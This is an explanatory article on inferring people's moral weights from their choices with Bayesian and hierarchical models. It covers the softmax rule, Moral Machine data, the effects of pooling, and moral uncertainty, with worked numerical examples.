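# Inferring an agent's moral principles from its actions, and representing uncertainty about morality

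## What does it mean to infer moral principles from actions?

Inferring moral principles from actions means working back from an agent's choices to the general considerations behind them, such as favouring kin, sharing equally or refusing to harm. People do this informally whenever they decide whom to trust. Researchers do it by modelling how likely an agent with given principles is to make each choice, then using the choices they observe to estimate how likely the agent is to hold those principles. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes an early version of this method for inferring ordinary goals, assuming that agents tend to act rationally to achieve their goals within the limits of their surroundings.

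Researchers in several fields want to make such inferences. Psychologists want to explain how children learn morality. A child rarely hears adults state their principles, let alone how much each one counts, yet from particular decisions she forms a view of how to treat people she has never met. Economists want to measure social preferences, meaning how much a person cares about other people's payoffs and the gaps between theirs and her own. Designers of machines that work alongside people need to know what those people are trying to achieve. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict choices from goals, from inverse models, which recover goals from choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine should act under uncertainty about human values, because treating its objective as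 fully specified leads to systematic misalignment. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) builds on that argument.

### One agent, two hypotheses, three choices

Suppose Nadia has one free Saturday a month. Every time, a relative and a stranger both ask for her help, and she can help only one of them. A neighbour sees whom she helps and tries to infer what she values.

The moral principle "she favours kin" predicts very little on its own, because many people who favour kin would still leave a cousin's hedge uncut to drive a stranger to hospital. The neighbour also needs a moral weight, a number for how much the principle counts against other considerations in Nadia's choices. He considers two hypotheses. On the kin hypothesis, a benefit to a relative counts three times as much for her as the same benefit to a stranger. On the impartial hypothesis, the two count equally. These hypotheses make up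 his hypothesis class, the set of all the possibilities an observer considers. Before the first Saturday he finds them equally plausible, so he gives each a prior probability of 0.5.

He still needs a rule that connects weights to choices. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the rule has to allow for lapses, and the usual one is the softmax choice rule (also known as the Luce choice rule or Boltzmann rationality):

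$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$ according to the agent's own weights, the sum is over all her options, and $\beta$ is a noise parameter that sets how closely her choices follow those values. With two options, only the difference in value matters. At $\beta = 1$, she chooses the better option 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 95% of the time if it is better by three.

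Suppose the neighbour now measures the gains from Nadia's help on a common scale and takes $\beta$ to be 1. On the first Saturday, Nadia could bring the relative a gain of 1 or the stranger a gain of 2, and she helps the relative. Under the kin hypothesis, the relative's gain counts as 3, so helping the relative is better than helping the stranger by one unit. Under the impartial hypothesis, it is worse by one unit.

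| Saturday | Gain to relative | Gain to stranger | Nadia helps | Probability of that choice, kin hypothesis | Probability of that choice, impartial hypothesis | Neighbour's probability for the kin hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | relative | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | relative | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | stranger | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed choices if that hypothesis is true. The neighbour uses Bayes' rule to get his posterior probabilities, multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one. Each Saturday's posterior becomes the prior for the next. Multiplied over all three choices, the likelihoods come to 0.267 for the kin hypothesis and 0.031 for the impartial one, a ratio of nearly nine to one.

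The second Saturday is the strongest evidence in the table because an impartial Nadia would hardly ever have made that choice, whereas under the kin hypothesis it was about as likely as not. On the third Saturday she helps the stranger, and the neighbour's probabilities barely change because both hypotheses made that choice likely. His conclusion also depends on his prior: if he had started with a probability of only 0.1 for the kin hypothesis, the same three Saturdays would have left him at 0.49. The 0.90 compares only the two hypotheses he considered. If Nadia in fact helps whoever telephones first, neither hypothesis describes her, but his two probabilities still sum to one.

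Real observers also have priors, and these can be wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) ran repeated dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two fixed pairs of payoffs for herself and a passive partner. Participants took turns predicting one another's choices before seeing them. Most choosers put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff but roughly nine times as much on their own, and predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate. But predictors also expected choosers to mind being behind their partner more than being ahead, and the choices showed the reverse.

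### What the noise parameter does

At $\beta = 0$ the softmax rule makes every option equally likely whatever the agent's weights. Each hypothesis then gives the same probability to anything Nadia does, so the neighbour's beliefs don't change. In the limit as $\beta$ grows, she always takes the option her weights favour, apart from ties, so the first Saturday permanently eliminates the impartial hypothesis. But if Nadia were impartial and made a single mistake, that would also permanently eliminate the hypothesis, even though it was true.

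Between these extremes, the neighbour's confidence depends heavily on $\beta$, which he may simply have assumed. Starting from equal priors, the same three choices give the kin hypothesis a posterior of 0.56 at $\beta = 0.2$, 0.90 at $\beta = 1$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta = 3$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person makes a choice that is suboptimal by her true goals, the likelihood of those goals falls exponentially as the observer's assumed $\beta$ rises. The paper favours erring low, because too low a value leaves the observer unsure but seldom badly wrong.

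Estimating $\beta$ from the choices is better than guessing it, but it isn't always clear what the estimate measures. Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate noise parameter to each person who predicted others' choices. They point out that this parameter reflects both how random the predictor believes the other player is and how inconsistently the predictor answers, and that their series of games was too short to separate the two.

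A deeper worry is that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from a person's values as uniform random noise, when some departures are systematic, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out. If Nadia helps relatives on the Saturdays after her mother has nagged her, softmax can only attribute that pattern to her weights or to noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which the chooser always takes the option that looks best to her but her valuations fluctuate from one occasion to the next. The two approaches are equivalent when the fluctuations follow one particular distribution. Softmax nevertheless remains the standard choice.

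### When several principles are in play

Nadia's case needed only one weight, but Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) use six in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, one for each kind of relationship that can carry moral obligation: to oneself, kin, one's in-group, all people, those with whom one has a direct relationship of give and take, and members of a wider cooperative community. More than one weight applies to a cousin who is also a friend. The three researchers call such a weighted set of principles a "moral theory". Philosophers usually reserve that phrase for a systematic account of which acts are right or how they rank, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most good overall.

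Extra weights make single choices ambiguous. Stanley and colleagues note that the same split of payoffs can come from generosity, guilt at being ahead, a wish to come out on top, or indifference. In the most familiar dictator game, where the chooser divides a fixed sum, giving the other player more also narrows the gap between them, so observing more choices cannot separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. They therefore drew each payoff at random from one to five, which gives 625 possible games, and in many of these the two motives favour different options.

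### Actions and judgments as evidence

The neighbour could also ask Nadia what she thinks people ought to do. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, distinguish moral decisions, about what to do oneself, from moral judgments, about whether an act is right or wrong, and describe hypocrisy as a disconnect between the two. Judgments are attractive as evidence because they cover situations Nadia will never face, and she sacrifices nothing by giving them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use actions and judgments together, assuming that one set of weights produces both.

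That assumption can fail badly. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20, which they could spend over 20 rounds to weaken or stop electric shocks to another person. The experimenters might multiply whatever participants kept by up to ten. Participants watched recordings of the shocks but believed they were live. They kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted that people would do less harm when the stakes were real.

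The groups were small, and the two versions differed in more than whether the choice was real. The real version involved 20 separate decisions with video of the consequences, while the imagined one was a single written question. When a second study added context to the imagined version, the answers moved step by step towards the real behaviour, so some of the gap reflects how little detail the question gave. But the gap is still large, and an observer who used the stated choices to estimate how much weight people give to others' pain would have been very wrong about the real choices.

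Real choices also vary in how much concern for others they suggest. Yu and colleagues review experiments in which people traded money for themselves against shocks to themselves or to a stranger, and on average they demanded more money to shock the stranger. This is consistent with the £12.52, since a person who keeps money when a stranger is shocked for it might keep even more if she received the shocks herself. But an observer who saw only one of these tasks would judge how much people care about harming others very differently from an observer who saw only the other.

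Moral philosophers are a useful test case because stating principles is part of their job. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) report that 60% of the ethics professors they surveyed rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the non-philosophers said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. An observer who saw only the dinners would infer a much smaller difference between the groups than their stated judgments suggest. These percentages do not show that any ethicist acted against her own view, because the 37% could all be among those who did not rate eating meat as bad. Whether ethicists live by their stated views more closely than their colleagues do depends on the issue. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), by the same researchers,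 compares ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest link between attitude and behaviour for voting but the weakest for charitable giving.

A mismatch between what someone does and what she says is right may not mean that she acted against her principles. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* revisits an older experiment in which 57% of participants did not help a person in distress, while 72% later told an interviewer that helping had been the right thing to do. If both figures describe the same participants, at least 29% did not help but later said that helping had been right. The traditional interpretation is that they failed to live up to their judgment. The article proposes instead that judgment and action form a unity, so those who did not help had judged, at that moment, that not helping was right. That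 reading makes actions perfect evidence of judgments, but only by assuming in advance that people never act against their own better judgment (weakness of will).

Judgments are noisy too. Psychologists have often labelled approval of killing one person to save many a "utilitarian" response, and then inferred that the person who gave it was reasoning as a utilitarian. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects that a utilitarian reasoner who sometimes makes mistakes will sometimes approve and sometimes disapprove, so one answer is not enough to identify the reasoning behind it. In Bayesian terms, judgments need a separate likelihood with its own allowance for error. An observer should then rely on what Nadia did on past Saturdays to predict whom she will help next month, but has more reason to ask her when trying to learn what she believes is right.

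### Three uncertainties

Suppose the neighbour watches Nadia for years and becomes almost certain that she counts relatives three times as much as other people. The neighbour then has little uncertainty about which principles Nadia holds, but Nadia herself may still be quite unsure whether she ought to count relatives so heavily.

Nadia's doubt is an instance of moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Philosophers describe such a person as having credences, or degrees of belief, in several moral theories. How she should then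 act is a further question. The neighbour's uncertainty about Nadia is separate from her own, since he may know that she is torn, or have no idea what she thinks when her mind is made up.

Moral uncertainty and noisy choice can be hard to tell apart from behaviour. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studies dilemmas over scarce organs in which one permitted answer is to flip a coin, and treats indecision, which others might see as noise, as a possible sign of unresolved moral conflict. A neighbour who modelled Nadia's choices only with softmax would see her waver and conclude that she is erratic or that the options were nearly equal in value to her. She might instead be unsure which moral view is correct.

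Anyone can also be uncertain about what is right, even an onlooker with no interest in Nadia. The neighbour's calculation cannot reduce this uncertainty, because his likelihoods give the probability of her choices if she has certain weights, not the probability that those weights are good. He would have reached 0.90 whether favouring kin threefold is admirable, permissible or wrong. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that some societies regard favouring kin as corruption and others as an obligation. An observer could infer both sets of weights correctly and still not know which society is right.

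An observer who knows what people value needs a further premise to infer what is right, for instance that these people are reliable judges of what is right. That may well be true of some people, but their choices do not establish it. To check their reliability, the observer would need to know the right answers independently, which he did not to begin with. Someone who thinks that right and wrong consist in what a community values could infer what is right more directly, but that is a position in moral philosophy and needs its own defence.

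These uncertainties are easy to confuse because each can be represented as probabilities over the same list of theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers a robot in a burning building that can either rescue an unconscious patient or save enough insulin to treat dozens. It uses credences in ethical theories to represent uncertainty about which theories should be used to evaluate the robot's options, and it connects the plurality of theories with the diversity of people's evaluations. Suppose that 60% of the people consulted favour saving the insulin, and that a designer gives a credence of 0.6 to a theory that agrees with them. The 0.6 could be the share of people who favour saving the insulin or the designer's degree of belief in the theory. She might know the share exactly and still be wholly unsure whether the majority is right. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) distinguishes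 moral uncertainty, which is not knowing which act or theory is right, from moral pluralism, which is the fact that people hold a variety of reasonable views.

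## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model infer moral weights from a few choices?

A child learning morality has a harder problem than Nadia's neighbour, who had one person to study and one weight to estimate. The child sees dozens of people make choices, few of which repeat, and has to estimate several weights for each person. She also needs to predict how these people would treat someone none of them has met. If she studied each person separately, she would need far more choices than she ever sees.

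A hierarchical Bayesian model needs fewer choices because it infers individuals' weights and the distribution of weights in their group together, so each estimate informs the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built one to show how children could learn so much from so little evidence. They compare the problem to learning a language, where children also learn general rules from a limited sample.

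### How much one person values another

The model begins with an agent who cares only about herself, so her utility is simply her own welfare:

$$U_i^0(s) = R_i(s)$$

Here $R_i(s)$ is the welfare that agent $i$ gets in situation $s$. Welfare can include pleasure, but also achievement, liberty or anything else that is good in itself. An agent with this utility would never give up anything for someone else, and she would have no basis for deciding which of two other people to help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add other people's welfare:

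$$U_i^1(s) = (1-\gamma_i)\,U_i^0(s) + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{i,j}\,U_j^0(s)$$

The agent's utility is now a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with weight $1-\gamma_i$ on her own and $\gamma_i\alpha_{i,j}$ on person $j$'s. The parameter $\gamma_i$ sets how much she cares about others in general, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ how much she cares about person $j$ in particular. Both lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma_i = 0$ she is selfish again. If she is unsure what an action will lead to, she averages the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She then chooses by the softmax rule.

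An observer could try to infer every $\alpha$ directly. But 20 people have 380 of them, since each person may value each of the other 19 differently, and none of the 380 would help him predict how anyone will treat a newcomer. The researchers instead derive each $\alpha$ from the agent's principles:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \phi_{i,j} + \sum_{p} w_i^p \, f^p(i,j)$$

The function $f^p(i,j)$ equals 1 if the relationship between $i$ and $j$ falls under principle $p$, and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ places weight $w_i^p$ on that principle. To calculate how much $i$ values $j$, the observer adds up $i$'s weights on all the principles that cover their relationship. The extra term $\phi_{i,j}$ represents an attachment that no principle explains, such as love for one particular person.

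Five of the six principles concern other people and so determine $\alpha$. The in-group can be defined by any shared affiliation that the culture treats as morally relevant, such as religion or nationality. Direct reciprocity covers the agent's own friends, and indirect reciprocity extends to friends of friends or employees of the same organisation. The sixth weight, on self, sets the balance between the agent's own welfare and everyone else's through $\gamma_i = 1 - w_i^{\text{self}}$. All six weights are positive and sum to one.

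Suppose Nadia puts a weight of 0.4 on self, 0.2 on kin and 0.1 on each of the other four principles, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.6. These weights match the earlier kin hypothesis, where a relative's benefit counts three times as much as a stranger's.

| Person | Principles that apply | $\alpha$ | Most of her own welfare Nadia would give up to bring this person one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | all people | 0.1 | 0.15 |
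| Member of her in-group | all people, in-group | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Relative | all people, kin | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Relative who is also a friend | all people, kin, direct reciprocity | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The last column is $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, the point at which her loss and the other person's gain balance in her utility. If a cousin she has never met moves to town, the observer can read the value for him from the third row without seeing her make any choices about him.

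Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ as weighing her own utility equally with other people's, but this is true only for someone whose $\alpha$ is 1. Because the weights sum to one, principles alone cannot raise $\alpha$ above $\gamma$. Nadia's $\gamma$ is 0.6, yet she still counts her own welfare more than anyone else's.

### Learning about the person and the group at once

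The observer now has six weights to infer for each person. The hierarchical part of the model is an assumption about how these weights vary from person to person:

$$W_i \sim \text{Normal}(W^g_{\text{norm}}, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of person $i$'s weights, $W^g_{\text{norm}}$ is the average set in her group $g$, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ from that average. Each member's weights are therefore the group's weights plus individual variation, then rescaled to be positive and sum to one.

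The observer infers the group's average weights from its members' choices, and uses his current estimate of that average as a prior for each member. If he has seen nine villagers put relatives first, he expects the tenth to do the same. If she doesn't, he revises his estimate of her weights a lot and his estimate of the village's average a little. He could instead assume one average for all of humanity, or let the groups' averages vary around a universal one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention both options and treat their own choice as provisional.

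There is one more unknown. The observer can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but he can't see who has a reciprocal relationship. He has to infer that from behaviour too, so Bayes' rule becomes:

$$P(W \mid \text{choices}) \propto \sum_{f^{d}} \sum_{f^{i}} P(\text{choices} \mid W, f^{d}, f^{i})\, P(W)\, P(f^{d})\, P(f^{i})$$

This is the neighbour's calculation with two added sums, over every possible pattern of direct ($f^d$) and indirect ($f^i$) reciprocity, so the result does not depend on guessing who is friends with whom. The prior on direct reciprocity favours patterns with few such relationships. For indirect reciprocity, each person has a prior probability of 0.5 of belonging to the cooperative community.

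These priors can determine how the observer interprets an ambiguous act. Suppose a villager is generous to two members of an out-group. She may put a high weight on all people, or she may strongly favour her own group and happen to have two friends outside it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point to this ambiguity in the excuse that someone can't be racist because some of his best friends are black.

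### Twenty simulated agents

The researchers tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents, each with one relative, split into two equal groups. The agents faced two kinds of decision. In one, an agent could do nothing or give up an amount $A$ so that someone else gained $A + B$. In the other, she gave either $A$ to one person or $A + B$ to another, with nothing at stake for herself. The researchers drew $A$ and $B$ at random, each with a mean of 10, except that $B$ was zero half the time in the second kind of decision. When $B$ was zero, both recipients would gain the same amount, so only the agent's relationships to them could favour one over the other.

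A learner in this society observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions. Five hundred decisions is an average of 25 per agent, but the great majority came from the learner's kin and in-group, as they might for a real child. The learner's estimates for these agents quickly became accurate, but it remained markedly uncertain about the out-group. Pooling could help little there, because the learner had not observed any out-group member well enough to generalise to the rest. The learner identified the cooperative community quickly, but it identified individual friendships more slowly and less accurately because they were rare.

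The results show that the inference can recover weights from unevenly spread observations under fairly favourable conditions. The simulated agents chose exactly as the learner assumed they did, so the test could not show whether people choose this way. Their choices were also not very noisy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5, and at that value Nadia from the table, with 10 units to give to either a relative or a stranger, would choose the relative 99.8% of the time. They computed only the most probable set of weights, with no margin of error. A learner who kept only those numbers could not tell a well-supported weight for her cousin from a weight for an outsider that was nearly a guess.

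The researchers acknowledge a trade-off in how much structure a learner should assume. A learner that assumes too little, for instance by inferring each $\alpha$ separately, learns slowly and generalises badly, but assuming too much may leave it unable to represent the values people really have.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also propose two ways the learner might set her own weights after inferring what other people value. In external alignment, she moves her weights towards those of the people she values, and those she values more have more influence. A child attached only to her mother first adopts her mother's weights, but if these include a high weight on the in-group, the child comes to value its other members and their weights begin to influence hers. In internal alignment, she changes her weights to fit attachments that her principles do not explain. A father who treats gay people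 as an out-group and then learns that his own child is gay can resolve the conflict by lowering his weight on the in-group and raising his weight on all people. In simulated societies that began by favouring kin and in-group, impartial weights predominated after three generations if a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random. If people instead became attached mainly to those they met most often, the change took around ten generations, and without internal alignment it hardly happened. Internal alignment can also narrow an impartial agent's weights if the agent hates one person.

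### Self-driving cars and real respondents

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same approach to answers from real people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each option kills some characters and saves others. In one scenario, staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers, a child and two adults.

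Each session has 13 scenarios, which draw on 20 kinds of characters that differ in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. The scenarios also vary in whether characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For every answer, the site records the response time and the respondent's approximate location. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people in over 180 countries.

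However, each person gives few answers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) draws on a dataset of 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. These answers are also judgments about what a car should do. Respondents sacrifice nothing by giving them, and the site requires them to pick one of the two outcomes.

Kim and colleagues describe each option by a list $\Theta$ of the characters it would save and their circumstances. They then convert this list into counts of 18 abstract features, using a table $A$ of zeros and ones that records which features each character has. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, reuse the scheme and list features such as male, female, young, old, pregnant, doctor, criminal, human, passenger and crossing illegally, along with a feature for the act of swerving itself.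 Any consideration missing from the list cannot receive a weight. The value of an option is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by the respondent's weight $w$ for that feature:

$$u(\Theta) = w^{\top} A\,\Theta$$

The probability that she chooses to swerve depends on how much better swerving is than staying:

$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{swerve}} - u_{\text{stay}})}}$$

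Suppose swerving would save a female doctor and staying would save a man. Both are human, so the weight on being human cancels out and the respondent's choice provides no evidence about it. If the respondent's other weights are 0.3 for female, 0.1 for male, 0.8 for doctor and −0.4 for swerving, then swerving is better by 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the respondent swerves 65% of the time.

This formula is the softmax rule for two options with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made the weights sum to one and set the noise separately. But here the weights can be any size, and their size also determines how consistent the respondent is. Doubling all her weights changes her predicted answers in the same way as doubling $\beta$. So large weights can mean that she cares a great deal about these features or only that she answers consistently, and we cannot tell which from the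 formula.

As before, each person's weights come from a normal distribution around her group's average, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that the principles vary independently of one another, while Kim and colleagues also infer which weights vary together. In a culture where people who give infants a high weight tend to give pregnant women one too, the observer can learn about a respondent's weight on pregnancy from a scenario that contains no pregnant woman. But this flexibility adds many unknowns, since a covariance matrix for 18 features contains 171 distinct numbers. In their illustration, Kim and colleagues infer such a matrix from 1,287 answers by 99 people in Denmark.

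### What pooling does to one person's estimate

Pooling combines what a person's own choices suggest about her with what the observer knows about her group. Suppose an observer has studied one group's answers on the Moral Machine and found that its members' weight on youth averages 2, with a variance of 0.25. A weight of 2 means saving the young character 88% of the time when the two characters differ only in that one is young, ignoring any preference about swerving. A new member's few answers suggest a weight of only 0.5, with a variance of 1.

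If both sources of information are roughly normal, he should weight each in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The group's precision is 4 and that of the new member's own answers is 1:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{4 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.5}{4 + 1} = 1.7 \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{4 + 1} = 0.2$$

The group counts four times as much as the person, because her own answers are few and noisy.

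Suppose two members, Ana and Tom, both gave answers that suggest a weight of 0.5. Ana's true weight is 1.8, close to the group's average, and her answers were misleading by chance. Tom is a dissenter whose true weight is 0.5.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| True weight on youth | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate from own answers alone, with 95% interval | 0.5 (−1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 (−1.5 to 2.5) |
| Pooled estimate, with 95% interval | 1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) | 1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) |
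| Error before pooling | 1.3 | 0 |
| Error after pooling | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Pooling almost eliminates the error about Ana but creates a large one about Tom. The observer now expects Tom to save the young character 85% of the time, but Tom would do so 62% of the time. The observer is also more confident about both people than before, and the new interval for Tom excludes the true value. This can happen because the formula for the variance contains the two precisions but not the distance between the person's estimate and the group's average. An observer who relies on it therefore becomes more confident by the same amount whether the two sources agree or conflict.

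If weights in the group really follow a normal distribution, this is a good trade-off. Tom would be three standard deviations below the average, and only about one member in 740 would be that far below it. But real groups may contain minorities with very different weights. For this reason, Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questions the normal distribution's assumption that nearly everyone's weights are close to their group's norm. Suppose that 5% of the group have a weight of 0.5, and the rest follow the original distribution. An observer who knew this would give someone with Tom's answers a 13% probability of belonging to the minority. The simple normal model gives only a 0.4% probability that Tom's weight is 0.5 or lower.

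Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed the group variance in advance. Kim and colleagues inferred it from the data, but this is only a partial remedy. If the whole group is diverse, the inferred variance will be large, and the observer will rely more on each person's own answers. With a group variance of 4 instead of 0.25, the pooled estimate for Tom would be 0.8. But a minority of 5% raises the variance only to about 0.34, which still leaves the estimate at about 1.56. More evidence about Tom does improve his estimate. With the original group distribution and ten times as much information from his own answers, it falls to 0.93, and with a hundred times as much it falls to 0.56.

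Wiedeman and colleagues used simulated respondents to test the assumption that moral weights are normally distributed across a population. They gave a hierarchical Bayesian model the true average and covariance of each simulated population, which a real observer would have to estimate, and compared it with a neural network trained on up to 2,000 respondents. The network did better when the weights were not normally distributed. Further training on eight of a person's own answers made no significant difference to the network's accuracy, so it predicted everyone's answers from patterns in the population alone. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about a particular individual.

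### Training on eight answers, testing on five

To test their model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models.

| Model | What the weights apply to | Separate weights for each person? | Infers group average and covariance? |
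|---|---|---|---|
| Character model | characters and their circumstances | no | no |
| Shared-weights model | 18 features | no | no |
| Separate-people model | 18 features | yes | no |
| Hierarchical model | 18 features | yes | yes |

Comparing the character model with the shared-weights model isolates the benefit of abstraction. If the observer thinks in terms of features, an answer about a female doctor also informs him about male doctors and other women. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the shared-weights model to individual weights, and its advantage over the separate-people model to information from the group. These two comparisons are less clean than the first because the hierarchical model, unlike the two simpler ones, also infers how the weights vary together. Some of either advantage could come from knowing, for example, that concern for infants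 and concern for pregnant women tend to go together.

The hierarchical model predicted better as the groups grew, and so did the two models that use one set of weights for everyone. The separate-people model could not improve, because it uses nothing about one person to predict another. It has to estimate each person's 18 weights from eight choices between two options, and very different sets of weights can fit those choices equally well.

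Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies on a graph but give no percentages in the text. Sivill, who adapted the method to another dataset, reports an accuracy of 82%. Her data came from a virtual-reality driving study in which 201 people each steered through 24 test scenarios. The study involved only six features, such as elderly, kneeling and self-preservation, so her figure doesn't show how accurate the model is on the Moral Machine. She chose laboratory data partly because she doubted that visitors to a game-like website take its questions seriously.

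Any such percentage also needs to be compared with the highest accuracy possible. If a respondent would choose to swerve 70% of the time in some scenario, even an observer who knew her weights exactly would predict her answer correctly only 70% of the time. Wiedeman and colleagues showed this limit in their simulations by including a predictor that knew every person's true weights.

The test also provides little evidence about cultures. Kim and colleagues treated each random sample of respondents as one group and inferred a norm for it. This shows whether pooling across visitors to the site helps prediction, but not whether the people of one country share a norm. They also trained and tested the model on the same kind of dilemma, and they suggest testing whether weights learned from one kind predict answers to another.

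### Is the chooser torn, or is the observer ignorant?

Kim and colleagues next tested whether the model could predict how difficult a dilemma would be. They took the predicted probability $p$ that a respondent chooses to swerve and calculated its distance from one half, $|p - 0.5|$, which they called "certainty of decision". They then compared this measure with response times for 22,451 judgments by 1,727 people in the United States, excluding answers that took longer than two minutes. On average, people answered faster when the measure was high. They infer that when the model cannot predict a respondent's answer, she finds the dilemma hard because she is nearly indifferent between the options.

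But a probability near one half can also reflect the observer's uncertainty about what the respondent values. Two observers might both predict that a respondent will swerve with a probability of 0.5. One has seen her answer hundreds of similar questions and knows that she values the two options equally. The other has seen few of her answers and thinks she is equally likely to value swerving two units more or two units less than the alternative. She would swerve 88% of the time if she values it more and 12% of the time if she values it less, which averages to 50%. The certainty measure is zero for both observers, though only the first has learned that she is indifferent.

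Asking her the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. If she swerves the first time, the well-informed observer still predicts a 0.5 probability that she will swerve the second time. The ignorant observer now thinks she probably favours swerving, and his prediction rises to 0.79. The difference is also visible in their posterior distributions, which are narrow for the well-informed observer and wide for the ignorant one, but the certainty measure reduces each distribution to a single number.

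The response times are some evidence for Kim and colleagues' interpretation. If every prediction near one half came from the observer's ignorance, respondents would have no obvious reason to slow down on those questions. But the link between slow responses and predictions near one half doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is the respondents' own. It is an average over thousands of judgments, and it would appear even if indifference explained only some of those predictions. Part of the link could also have a different cause, since scenarios with many mixed characters take longer to read and may be harder for the model to predict.

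Pooling can also cause the opposite mistake. The pooled estimate put Tom's probability of saving the young character at 85%, a certainty of 0.35. His true probability was 62%, a certainty of only 0.12. The observer would describe him as sure of his answer when he was nearly undecided, because most other members of the group were sure of theirs.

Response times are more useful if the observer uses them to infer the weights. *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma* (Kim, Pescetelli et al., 2018) does this with 6,500 decisions by 500 Moral Machine respondents. In a drift-diffusion model, the chooser accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The more she prefers one option, the faster the evidence builds up and the sooner she answers. A quick answer therefore suggests that she had a clear preference, even if the observer could not have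 predicted which option she would choose. The researchers report that their model predicts both choices and response times, and that it infers different sources of uncertainty separately.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gives a rough idea of how large each kind of uncertainty can be. Its participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the first study, non-linear models fitted to the same participant's answers agreed on an average of 81% of all possible comparisons. When the researchers replaced the real answers with those of a perfectly consistent decision-maker, agreement rose only to 88%. About 12 of the 19 percentage points of disagreement therefore came from learning a person's policy from a limited number of answers, rather than from inconsistent choices.

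## How can rules and duties be inferred, if the agent is not weighing outcomes?

Suppose Nadia refuses to lie. Her neighbour could give lying a negative weight in his model, as the model of the self-driving-car dilemmas did for swerving. With a weight of −10 and $\beta$ at 1, the model predicts with 99.9% probability that she will refuse to lie for a gain of 3. For a gain of 20, it predicts just as confidently that she will lie. Changing the weight only changes how large the gain must be before the model predicts a lie, whereas a strict rule forbids lying however large the gain is.

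Making the weight infinite doesn't solve the problem, because a single lapse would then permanently eliminate the hypothesis. And if Nadia had to choose between lying and breaking another absolute rule, the model could not rank her options. Everyday choices also may not help the neighbour distinguish a heavy weight from a strict rule, because the two predict almost the same behaviour if nobody has ever offered Nadia more than 3 for a lie.

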